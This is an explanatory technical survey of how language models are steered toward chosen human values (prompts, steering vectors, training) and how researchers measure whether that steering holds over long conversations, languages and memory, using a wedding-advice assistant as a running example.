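# Does value steering of language models last? Testing it over long conversations, across cultures and in extended use

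## What it means to steer a model toward a value, and for the steering to hold

Value steering is any intervention meant to make a language model express a chosen value more or less. The target value is the value, or set of priorities, that the intervention aims at, such as security for a savings adviser or independence for a careers coach. Developers steer with written instructions, with changes to a model's internal computation while it generates text, or with training. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the evidence that such steering works comes from single replies. But people use these systems for much longer than one reply, in many languages and often with stored memory, and a value that appears in the first answer may not persist later in the conversation.

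Suppose a company runs a family-advice assistant with a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, that tells the model to give weight to respect for tradition. A woman planning her wedding asks whether she really needs the long religious ceremony her grandparents expect. The first reply starts from the custom and suggests asking her grandparents what it means to them. By the fiftieth turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), the conversation has covered caterers, money and a quarrel with a sister, and she has written several times that it is her own day. When she then asks about the vows, the advice may no longer start from the custom, even though the instruction is still at the top of the text, unchanged.

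Then she switches to Turkish so that her mother can read along. A week later she opens a new session, and the application supplies a summary of the old one, including a line about her dislike of family pressure. The company could check at each of these points whether the model still gives tradition the weight the company asked for, and a good result at one point would not show that the steering held at the others.

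### Which values, and how they relate

Much of the work on value steering takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory has ten. His *Basic Human Values* describes values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance from person to person and serve as guides in life.

| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
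| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
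| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order matters because the values form a circle. Neighbouring values share motives, so someone who pursues achievement often strengthens their own power too. Values on opposite sides conflict, so openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. For example, stimulation conflicts with tradition because pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs. Surveys in 67 nations support this structure for people. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines whether language models have a similar internal structure by steering toward one value and measuring what happens to the others. If they do, steering a model toward tradition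 would also push it toward conformity and security, and away from self-direction.

Schwartz puts tradition and conformity in a single wedge of the circle because both involve yielding to outside expectations. Tradition is on the outside of the wedge because it conflicts more sharply with the values opposite. Conformity means yielding to people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means yielding to customs and religious ideas handed down from the past. Advice to do whatever her mother wants would express conformity, while advice to keep the rite, even over her mother's objections, would express tradition. A measure that didn't distinguish the two values would count both kinds of advice as success.

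Research on whole cultures more often uses two axes from the World Values Survey, a long-running programme of national surveys. The survey's *Values Change the World* describes the first axis as running from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies near the traditional end strongly value religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. The second axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour quality of life, tolerance and a say in decisions. In the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the second axis also measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

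Although the axes describe differences between societies, researchers can place individuals on them too. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built simulated people from real survey respondents and rated each one high, medium or low on both axes, using answers to ten questions. The traditional end of the survey axis combines religion, authority, family and nation. This is much broader than Schwartz's value of tradition, so a model could move on one measure without moving on the other.

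### Three places to intervene

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ)

Here xₜ is the next token and x₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it: the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The index t counts tokens, not turns. The function f is the model's computation, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The weights θ are the billions of numbers fixed in training. Each of the three ways to steer acts on a different part of the formula.

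A system prompt changes x₍<ₜ₎. It can name a value or describe a person for the model to imitate. Cultural prompting, for instance, tells a model to answer as someone from a named country or culture. A prompt can also specify how strongly to favor or reject the value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) uses four grades, from a person who "strongly values" something to one who "strongly rejects" it. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone who can write to the model can steer it this way, including a user who wants to steer it toward the opposite value.

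Activation steering changes the computation f while it runs. Between input and output, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The intervention adds a second list to the first:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activations at one chosen layer, v is the steering vector, α is a single number that sets the strength and direction of the steering, and h′ is the result that the model passes to later computations. For example, if the vectors had three numbers instead of thousands, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0.5, 0, −0.5) and α = 2, then h′ would be (1.2, −1.0, −0.5).

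The vector comes from examples. A researcher collects N pairs of responses to the same prompts, one response in each pair showing the target value and one not, and runs them all through the model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the usual recipe, the average difference between the two sets of activations:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two responses in pair i. Under the most common version, contrastive activation addition, the system adds v at every token position during generation, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). An older version uses one pair of prompts and adds the difference at a single position.

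The effect of a negative α depends on the examples. If they contrast text that expresses tradition with text that doesn't, a negative α steers away from tradition, but not necessarily toward any other value. Liscio and colleagues instead contrast text expressing one value with text expressing the opposite value on the circle, so a negative α steers toward that opposite value.

Training changes θ. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it on smaller sets of examples or human judgements. Value training is part of post-training. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses training pairs in which one response strongly expresses a Schwartz value and the other does not. It applies direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, to a small set of added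 weights. Its steering vectors come from the same source of pairs, so comparing them with the trained weights mainly compares methods rather than datasets.

The formula suggests that the effects of the three methods will change differently over time. The system prompt has a fixed number of tokens, so it becomes a smaller share of the text as the text grows. A steering vector is added again at every token, so its strength does not shrink, though the activations it is added to may be quite unlike those in the examples. Changes to the weights last until someone trains the model again. Liscio and colleagues stress a drawback of this permanence, which is that training fixes the value profile in advance and leaves little room to adapt to the next user.

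### What changes after the first reply

A distribution shift occurs when a system runs under different conditions from those it was built or tested in. Its inputs then come from a different probability distribution, so a good test score doesn't guarantee good performance. Such shifts are common in value steering. For example, a researcher may build a steering vector from short, self-contained pieces of advice and then apply it in the middle of a long argument.

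Five changes can test whether steering holds, and the wedding case contains four of them: the conversation gets longer, the user pushes against the value, text accumulates in the conversation and then in stored memory, and the language changes, perhaps along with the culture. The fifth happens out of the user's sight, when the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

Stored memory differs from a long conversation because it keeps only a selection of what was said. In the simulations by Atif and colleagues, a summary of each finished discussion includes the topic, the course of the argument, the simulated person's decisions, any change of stance, and an estimate of the effect on both survey axes. Later discussions start from that summary, so a mistaken line about changed values would become part of the input to all of them.

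Language and culture also need to be treated separately. Translating the bride's question into Turkish changes the words but not the family, whereas moving the wedding to another country changes which customs there are to respect. Schwartz defines tradition in terms of whatever one's own culture or religion provides, so the right advice can change even though the target value is still called tradition. Further training changes the model's weights θ, on which everything else depends, so a vector computed from the old weights may not steer the new model the same way.

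In ordinary use these shifts happen together. By turn fifty the bride's conversation is long and full of her objections, and either the length or the objections could have caused a change in the advice. To find the cause, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other steady.

### When a change is a failure

Atif and colleagues separate two properties that a single score would combine. Instantiation is whether the model expresses the target value at the start, and retention is whether a value expressed at the start remains after repeated discussion. Instantiation has to be checked first because many failures occur at the start, and a model that never expressed a value such as tradition cannot lose it, so its scores may look stable.

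A comparison with the unsteered model sharpens both ideas. Let sₖ be the strength with which the steered model expresses the target value at turn k, and bₖ the baseline, meaning the score of the same model in the same conversation without steering. The effect of the steering at turn k is then

Dₖ = sₖ − bₖ

and for the steering to work at the start, D₁ has to be clearly above zero. For it to last, later values of Dₖ have to stay near D₁. The subtraction catches two mistakes. A model may express the target value simply because it favours that value when nobody steers it (its default leaning), in which case s₁ is high and D₁ is close to nothing. Or sₖ may fall because the conversation has turned to something where the value hardly comes up, and then bₖ may well fall too.

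That second case is common and need not count as drift, which is a change in expressed values that the steering did not call for. Schwartz (2022) notes that a value influences action when it is both relevant in the context and important to the person. Respect for tradition, for example, is not relevant to a spreadsheet formula for the catering budget. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) makes relevance a condition of steering. A classifier first checks whether a question concerns values, and the system adds the vector only if it does. A fairer test for drift is to ask a question at turn fifty that is similar to the first one. Even then, some of the difference may be noise, because models' answers are sensitive to the wording of a question.

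Sometimes the steering itself calls for a change. If the company rewrites its instruction to favour independence, the advice should change too, and a model that kept favouring tradition would be failing. The bride's remark that it is her own day is harder to judge, because the transcript can't settle whether it sets a new target or puts pressure on the old one. Liscio and colleagues point out that a model may reasonably mirror a user's values to fit the user's circumstances, or voice contrasting ones so that the user hears the other side. The company should welcome the shift toward independence if it wants mirroring, but treat it as a fault if it wants contrast. The tester therefore has to write down beforehand who may change the target, and how. Simulated people add a further complication. In the work of Atif and colleagues, they record after each discussion whether they intend to revise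 their values. Real people change their minds too, so a simulation that never did would also be wrong.

### Two acceptable poles

All this rests on the view that a model should be able to take on different legitimate sets of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call this steerable pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Given a question x and an attribute a, which may be a value, a school of thought or a culture, a steerable model produces a response y = M(x, a) that faithfully reflects a. Asked about the wedding with tradition as the target, it argues from tradition. The paper distinguishes this from two other kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" pluralist model would lay out every reasonable view, and a distributional one, asked many times, would favour the long ceremony about as often as some reference population does.

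They want this because a model trained so heavily toward one outlook that it cannot take up another is of little use to people who don't share that outlook. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation to a single user as cases of steerable pluralism. Kim and colleagues include intensity in the definition, so the measured intensity of the value in the response should be close to the requested intensity λ. Mild and strong respect for tradition are then different targets, and a model that gave the same response for both would miss at least one.

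Somebody still has to decide which attributes are open to choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026) limits the choice to perspectives "within safe boundaries", and Sorensen and colleagues would exclude hate speech, though they concede that the line is partly arbitrary. They also warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that this approach treats values as a control problem when people's values are often incomplete, in conflict, or still under negotiation. The bride and her grandparents are an example, since no setting of α will settle what the family wants. But if they reach an agreement and ask the assistant to plan around it, they will need the assistant to keep to it next week as well.

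Steering between tradition and independence differs from steering toward safety because both poles are acceptable. A developer who steers toward safety pushes away from behaviour that is undesirable whoever asks for it, and can treat a user who pushes back as an adversary. But the bride who wants a short ceremony is not attacking the system, and an evaluator cannot grade her assistant by counting harmful replies, since advice in either direction may be good. The evaluator can only judge the replies against the target that somebody chose. The model's default leaning also makes one pole easier to reach than the other. If a model already tends toward independence, an instruction to favour independence will look successful even if it does nothing, so an instruction to favour tradition is the harder test.

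## Measuring which values a model expresses

To calculate Dₖ, the effect of the steering at turn k, a tester has to express a model's behaviour as a number. Researchers do this with questionnaires, forced choices, judge models that rate text, rankings against reference texts, linear probes, and records of what a model does. These methods can give different results. For example, if the family-advice assistant describes itself as traditional but then recommends the short ceremony, it will score high on the questionnaire despite giving the wrong advice.

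### Questionnaires and forced choices

Psychologists measure Schwartz's values in people with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a set of short descriptions of what matters to different imaginary people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57-item revised version to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. This version measures 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten, with three items for each.

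The score for a value is the average of its three answers minus the average of all 57. Suppose the model answers 5, 5 and 4 on tradition, and its average over the whole questionnaire is 4.9. Its tradition score is then 4.67 − 4.9 = −0.23, so it rated tradition slightly below its overall average even though it agreed with all three tradition items. The subtraction corrects for respondents who rate everything highly, but it also means that the score for one value can fall just because the model rates other values higher.

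Models' answers to value questionnaires depend heavily on the prompt. Rozen and colleagues found that with plain instructions, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. When they told the models to answer as a person who holds a particular value, both the ranking of values and the correlations between them came close to human data. This is a problem for testing steering, because the steering instruction and the questionnaire items then describe the same value in similar terms. A model could match the wording and still give the same advice as it did before steering. *STONIC* (2026) keeps questionnaire answers separate from tests of which answer a model prefers, because recognising a value is different from preferring it.

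Ye and colleagues list other problems in their review. Some models agree with both a statement and its reverse, and some favour high or low ratings whatever the item. Models also tend to give socially acceptable answers. For example, they avoid reporting hedonism when asked directly but show it in response to indirect, contextual prompts. Models may also have seen the published items during training.

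A forced choice replaces the rating scale with two actions, labelled A and B. The tester can let the model answer or look at the probability it gives to each letter before it writes anything. The probabilities carry more information because they distinguish a model that chooses the traditional option with probability 0.55 from one that chooses it with probability 0.95. However, the letter itself can affect the answer. Suppose the assistant gives the long ceremony a probability of 0.80 when it is option A and 0.40 when it is option B. The average, 0.60, leans slightly toward tradition, but swapping the labels changes the probability by 0.40. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which correcting for a preference for "A" left models' answers to political questions uniformly random. They also report that forced choices on values often disagree with what the same models write freely.

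Another difficulty is that one choice usually involves several values. In a dilemma about whether a woman should disclose her health status, disclosure may express honesty, courage and compassion, while silence may express independence and privacy. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) separates these values with TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate individual players from the results of team games. The paper treats each value as a player and each action as a team, so a value's rating rises when the model chooses an action that expresses it. This works only if the same values appear in many different combinations.

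### Judge models

Most users read free text, so many testers give the reply to a judge model, a second language model that scores it. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) use one model to detect which of the ten Schwartz values appear in a reply and another to decide whether the reply encourages, discourages or neutrally discusses each of them. On 240 annotated examples, the judge was usable but noisier than a person. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while two human annotators reached 0.75 on detecting values and 0.81 on the full set of labels.

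Such labels are too coarse to show a gradual decline, so a tester might ask the judge for a number, say from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). Kim and colleagues tried this with several models as judges and found that scores for the same text could range from strongly negative to positive, depending on the judge. Rewording the prompt also changed the scores.

Agreement between a judge model and the model under test can also be misleading. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by people and by judge models. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies did not remove the difference.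 If a model describes itself as traditional and a judge model rates it that way, this is weak evidence that people would too.

### Ranking against reference texts

Kim and colleagues noticed that models differ in the absolute scores they give a text but are much more consistent about which of two texts supports a value more. Their VALUEFLOW evaluator therefore has the judge model rank texts by how strongly they support a value, and calculates the score from the ranking.

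The scoring system uses a database of reference texts, or anchors, for 32 values from several theories, with up to 10,000 texts for each value. Five models compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into scores from −10 to +10. For benevolence, "I did not helped an old lady up" scores −7.5, and a text about rescuing people from concentration camps scores +8.5. To score a new reply, the system picks five anchors from different parts of the scale, and the judge ranks all six texts from most supportive of the value to most opposed. The system does this three times, drawing new anchors each time.

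The Plackett–Luce model connects a ranking to the strengths of the texts in it. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: first the top text from all k, then the next from those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking π is

P(π | θ) = ∏ⱼ [ exp(θ(πⱼ)) / Σₗ≥ⱼ exp(θ(πₗ)) ]

where πⱼ is the text in position j and θ(πⱼ) is its strength. The product runs over all k positions, and each sum covers the text in position j and everything below it. The anchors' strengths are already known, so the system only has to find the strength of the reply that makes the observed rankings most probable.

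Here is a small example with two anchors. Anchor A favours the long ceremony and has strength 1, and anchor B dismisses it and has strength −1. The reply has unknown strength x. If the judge ranks them A, reply, B, then

P = e¹ / (e¹ + eˣ + e⁻¹) × eˣ / (eˣ + e⁻¹)

This probability is 0.39 for x = −1, 0.49 for x = 0 and 0.41 for x = 1. The maximum is at x ≈ 0.06, about halfway between the anchors, as expected. If the judge ranks the reply above both anchors in a second round, multiplying the two probabilities and maximising again gives x ≈ 1.31.

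That is higher than anchor A, and VALUEFLOW would not report it because it caps each score at the strongest anchor's. So if steering pushes replies above that cap, its effect can weaken somewhat before the score changes. Each value is also scored separately, so a reply that scores 5 for both tradition and security doesn't necessarily support them equally.

To compare ranking with direct rating, Kim and colleagues scored 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value both ways, using several judges.

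| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which judges disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Variances of 12.6 and 2.1 correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 and 1.4 points on the 20-point scale. The improvement looks real because agreement with human labels also rose, which wouldn't happen if ranking had only compressed the scores. In 29% of cases, however, the judges disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value, so a small positive score shouldn't count as support.

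The evaluator also has some of its judge's biases. Several models tended to favour one position, picking either the first text or the second regardless of content. Kim and colleagues chose Gemma 3 27B as the judge because it did this least. But Gemma 3 was also one of the ten models they tested for steerability, and judges may favour text like their own. To avoid this problem, Liscio and colleagues use a judge from outside the set of models they steer.

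### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of a text from a model's activations while it processes that text. The probe of Liscio and colleagues calculates

s = Wh + b

where h is the activation at the last token, taken from one chosen layer, and s is a list of ten scores, one for each Schwartz value. Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and leaves the language model itself alone.

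The training data came from three collections: about 21,000 short scenarios, 9,000 arguments and 37,000 model-written texts. Some texts had yes-or-no labels for a value and others had graded scores, so Liscio and colleagues converted both to a scale from 0 to 1 and trained on them together. They used 80% of the texts for training, 10% to decide when to stop, and 10% to choose the layer. They also measured accuracy on the texts used to choose the layer, so the reported figures are slightly too high, though accuracy differed little between neighbouring layers.

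Across three models, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, so given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, a probe scores the first higher about 83% of the time. The probes' scores had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the graded labels, so their ordering accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in the annotators' ordering. With that much error, a single reply's score is weak evidence of the values it expresses. An average over many conversations is more useful, particularly for comparing steered and unsteered runs of the same model.

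The averages also hide large differences between values. The rank correlation was about 0.75 for security and 0.80 for conformity, but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power and at most 0.07 for achievement. For tradition, the AUROC was 0.83 or more, while the rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.34. A probe like this could detect whether the wedding advice mentions tradition, but would be poor at distinguishing strong support from mild, which a tester needs to do when steering fades gradually.

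Some problems would remain even with more data. Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on standalone texts, then applied it to conversations without checking its scores there against human judgement. Subtracting the baseline removes any shift caused by length alone, provided length affects steered and unsteered conversations equally. With activation steering, the added vector could also change the probe's score directly, without changing the text. To avoid this, Liscio and colleagues ran the finished conversation through the model again without the vector and scored that run.

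Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not act on it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) gives an example from agents that navigate a grid or shop online, where "value" means the expected payoff of an action. A linear readout could recover the payoffs from the intermediate layers, but interventions at later layers influenced the agent's preferred action more consistently. The wedding assistant might likewise represent the grandparents' wishes clearly and still recommend the short ceremony.

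### Stated values, advice and action

The most direct evidence is what a model recommends or does. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) rewrites questionnaire items as realistic situations and scores the action that each of 25 models recommends. If a model can use tools, the tester can also record its tool calls, such as whether it books a two-hour slot at the temple or a twenty-minute one at the town hall.

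Records like these are good evidence of what the assistant did, but its reasons are easy to misread. It may have booked the town hall because the temple was full, and a single booking gives only one yes-or-no result. The situations can also determine the answer. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from different countries and developers produced almost identical value profiles in scenarios, with correlations near 1. The models may share the same values, but scenarios with one obviously sensible answer would give the same result.

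Several experiments have compared models' stated values with their behaviour. Rakshit and colleagues built DAISY, a set of 4,941 requests for advice that never name a value. For each request, a model first labelled whether advice to this user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. It then wrote the advice, and the judge model labelled the values in it. Macro-F1 measures how well the two sets of labels match, giving the three labels equal weight, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-4o scored about 0.45, while random labels would score about 0.30. On a sample of 500 requests, three other models scored between 0.44 and 0.48.

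Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the match in three of the four and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often included stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It also frequently endorsed benevolence and self-direction, but its advice matched its stated position on each value barely better than chance.

Some of this gap comes from the measurement. The judge makes mistakes, which lowers the match even for a perfectly consistent model. A short piece of advice also can't address all ten values, and any value it omits counts as neutral. But Contreras also found a gap when people rated the models on traits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily. The 25 models answered the questionnaire very consistently over 30 repetitions, but their answers correlated at only 0.09 with people's ratings of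 their behaviour. So a questionnaire can give consistent results and still predict almost nothing about a model's behaviour.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing questionnaire profiles with the probabilities that models assign to possible replies to real user queries. *Knowing But Not Doing* found a weak match between stated and enacted values in both humans and models. A test of steering therefore needs to check whether a change in the questionnaire score also appears in the model's advice.

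The values that even a single model appears to express in writing depend on how much it writes. Nair and Wang tested five families of open models with under ten billion parameters. They inferred value preferences both from the models' short choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas and from how early each value appeared when the models gave 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference. The two sets of preferences correlated weakly. Preferences from 5 arguments also matched those from 10 or 20 poorly, while those from 10 and 20 matched each other better, especially on everyday dilemmas.

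Comparing short answers with long ones changes the task as well as the length, since choosing an action is different from ordering arguments. Comparing 5 arguments with 20 isolates the effect of length better. Some of the variation is also random. One model, OLMo 7B, gave inconsistent preferences even when asked for the same ten arguments again. Still, if replies get shorter as a conversation goes on, some of the apparent drift may come from their length. Kim and colleagues limit every reply to 100 words, which keeps length from affecting the comparison.

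### Choosing instruments and estimating the noise

A tester should use at least two instruments that fail in different ways. If the same judge does both direct rating and ranking, and misunderstands a value such as tradition, the mistake will affect both results. It is better to pair ranking with a probe, which doesn't depend on the judge's reading of the text but does need access to the model's activations. For a closed model, the tester could combine ranking with recorded actions, or with forced choices in both label orders.

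Before treating a change in scores as drift, the tester also needs to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Scoring one reply many times measures only the judge's noise, so the tester has to generate a new conversation each time. In VALUEFLOW's 100-turn experiment, Kim and colleagues ran each condition 50 times. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, gives repeatable answers but hides this variation.

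The change in the steering effect, Dₖ − D₁, combines four averages: steered and unsteered, early and late. If each comes from n independent conversations whose scores have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the change is

SE = 2σ / √n

With σ = 2 points and n = 16, the standard error is 1 point, so an apparent fall of 1 point could easily be chance. The usual 95% threshold is about 2 points. Cutting the error to half a point takes 64 conversations for each average. If the early and late scores come from the same conversations, the tester should calculate the change within each conversation and use the spread of those changes instead. If the ranking score falls by more than the noise while the probe score stays level, someone should read the replies before deciding that the model has drifted.

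## Checking that the steering worked at the start

A test of whether steering lasts can mislead if it doesn't check that the steering worked at the start. Suppose a company steers 100 conversations toward tradition, and 40 of the first replies express it. By the end, 8 of those 40 conversations no longer do. The tester should report both that the steering failed at the start in 60 conversations and that it wore off in a fifth of the other 40. Reporting only that 8% of the conversations changed would hide the 60 initial failures and understate how often working steering wore off.

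### Simulated people who never expressed their values

Atif and colleagues measured both stages in simulated discussions. They drew about 1,200 people from eight cultural regions in the World Values Survey and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma 4 E4B play them. Each persona had a biography, a position on both survey axes and a randomly chosen communication style. Pairs of personas from different cultures then discussed a claim, such as that governments should raise the retirement age, in replies of up to 30 words. The study covers 3,895 conversations on 15 topics. Personas averaged about six conversations of about ten turns each.

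A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each persona on a five-point scale for each axis, for example from strongly traditional to strongly secular, with "balanced" in the middle. Under the strict rule, a persona with traditional values passed only if the judge rated it "leaning traditional" or "strongly traditional". The lenient rule also accepted "balanced". The starting score was based on the first two conversations, and the later score on the whole history.

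| Model | Faithful at the start, strict | Faithful at the start, lenient | Later drift, strict | Later drift, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Most personas failed the strict test at the start, and few changed afterwards. The percentages are rough, because the judge's agreement with two human annotators on 40 conversations was only 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35).

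The drift figures also count all personas, including those that failed at the start. If every Gemma persona that drifted had started out faithful, about 20% of the faithful ones would have lost their values. The same calculation gives 9% for Gemini and 4% for GPT-4o. These are upper limits, but the drift rate among Gemma's faithful personas may be much higher than 6.4%.

In a regression on the personas' features, personas at either end of either axis had lower odds of failing than the comparison group in all three models. Under Gemini 2.5 Flash, the odds for personas with survival values were only 0.035 times the comparison group's. The comparison group must therefore be the personas in the middle, which were the hardest to simulate. Some of this may come from the scoring, since the paper states the strict rule only for personas at one end of an axis and treats "balanced" as a deviation.

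Communication style also affected the failure rate. Persuasive personas had about 3.3 times the odds of failing with Gemini and Gemma, and 5.0 times with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o increase would raise a 50% failure rate to 83%. The researchers assigned styles at random, so the personas' backgrounds are unlikely to explain the difference. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade leads a model to use effective, socially acceptable arguments over ones that fit the persona.

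Another possible explanation is that a traditional persona sounds secular to the judge when it keeps asking for evidence. The "persuasive" personas were also told to be unreceptive, which meant demanding evidence and logical consistency before considering another view. They appear to have been compared with personas high on both persuasiveness and receptiveness, in which case only receptiveness differs. Either way, an instruction about tone can interfere with one about values, so the company should test its system prompt as a whole.

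Removing the demographic details and leaving only the assigned values seemed to raise strict faithfulness, to 71% for GPT-4o, 68% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. But this test used only 82 personas, so the margin of error is about 10 points and Gemma's gain could be chance. The 82 also covered all combinations of values evenly, while a fifth of the full sample was moderate on both axes. Moderate personas failed most often, so the smaller group would probably have scored higher even with demographic details. Running the same 82 personas both ways would be a fairer test. Strict drift was slightly higher without the details, at 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%, but that is only 3, 4 and 7 personas.

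### How a population can shift while individuals look stable

The group with both traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% of the assigned profiles to 18.4% of the final ones for GPT-4o, 37.2% for Gemini and 39.2% for Gemma. The group that was moderate on both axes shrank from 19.8% to 13.0%, 7.7% and 6.6%, respectively.

Individual drift can be low despite this shift because the population figures compare the assigned profile with the judge's final label, while the drift figures compare the judge's early label with its final one. If a persona with moderate values sounds concerned with survival from the first conversation, it adds to the population shift but counts as stable. Most of the shift had therefore probably happened by the second conversation.

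The topics may also have contributed, since crop prices, pensions and automation lead to talk about economic security whatever the speaker's values. The study has no unsteered baseline for the same conversations, so it can't separate this effect from the models' default leanings or show whether the personas with survival values needed their instructions to pass.

### Why the measured drift is probably too low

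The later score includes the first two conversations, which make up a third of the evidence for a persona with six conversations. Suppose the labels run from +2 (strongly traditional) to −2 (strongly secular), and a persona scores +2 in its first two conversations and 0 (balanced) in the other four. Its average is about 0.7, which rounds to "leaning traditional", so it would pass the strict test even though its last four conversations were balanced. Scoring only the last two conversations would show that the steering had faded. The judge also produced both labels in a single response, so one could influence the other.

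Atif and colleagues also reminded the models of their assigned values at every turn. Each new prompt began with the persona's biography, both value positions and the communication style. After a transcript of the discussion so far, it included a statement that values are "deeply ingrained" and an instruction that the reply must fit the persona's values. This is a much easier test than checking whether steering fades after a single instruction, such as the family-advice assistant's system prompt.

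Both features could hide drift. But the reminders should also have helped in the first two conversations, and most personas failed there anyway, so the evidence for early failure is stronger than the evidence for later stability.

The starting check should also use the same kind of measure as later checks. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of their own personas stayed stable during conversations, while observable signs of strong and moderate personas declined. Comparing a questionnaire at the start with a judge's rating at the end would mix self-descriptions with observable signs.

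### When the profile is only implied

Atif and colleagues wrote each persona's values into the prompt, but in many applications the model has to infer what a user wants from the conversation. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors*, compared the two situations. They generated 1,000 career-advice dialogues from simulated users' profiles and gave six open models either the profile or the dialogue. The models then answered 18 questions from the Value Survey Module, a questionnaire used to compare cultures.

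Answers varied with age and education in both formats, and larger differences between users generally produced larger differences in the answers. But the two formats didn't lead to the same answers for the same user. Answers from a user's profile and dialogue were only 0 to 10% closer to each other than answers from a profile and a randomly chosen user's dialogue. Qwen2.5 7B showed no improvement over random pairs, while QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, showed the largest.

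The distance measure compares only how often a model chose each option across all 18 questions, so a model that swapped its answers to two questions would still get a distance of zero. The dialogues were fairly explicit, with human raters giving them an average of 3.6 out of 5 for the number of personal attributes the user mentioned outright. Subtler hints might produce an even weaker match.

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested subtler hints using everyday preferences, such as tastes in food. Their simulated users expressed each preference in four ways, ranging from a direct statement to clues spread over several sessions. Models, including GPT-5, followed the preferences less well as users expressed them less explicitly. Multiple-choice questions gave misleadingly high scores because the correct option often stood out. Scores were typically closer to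 chance when the models had to judge a single option. A forced-choice test of the wedding assistant could likewise overstate how well the steering worked.

Where the information appears also affects how much a model responds to it. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled users' age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20, human-written chat histories in 9, and names in the system prompt in 1. For most of these tasks, a difference would be unwanted bias, but a lack of response to subtle cues would be a problem for a company that relies on them to steer a model.

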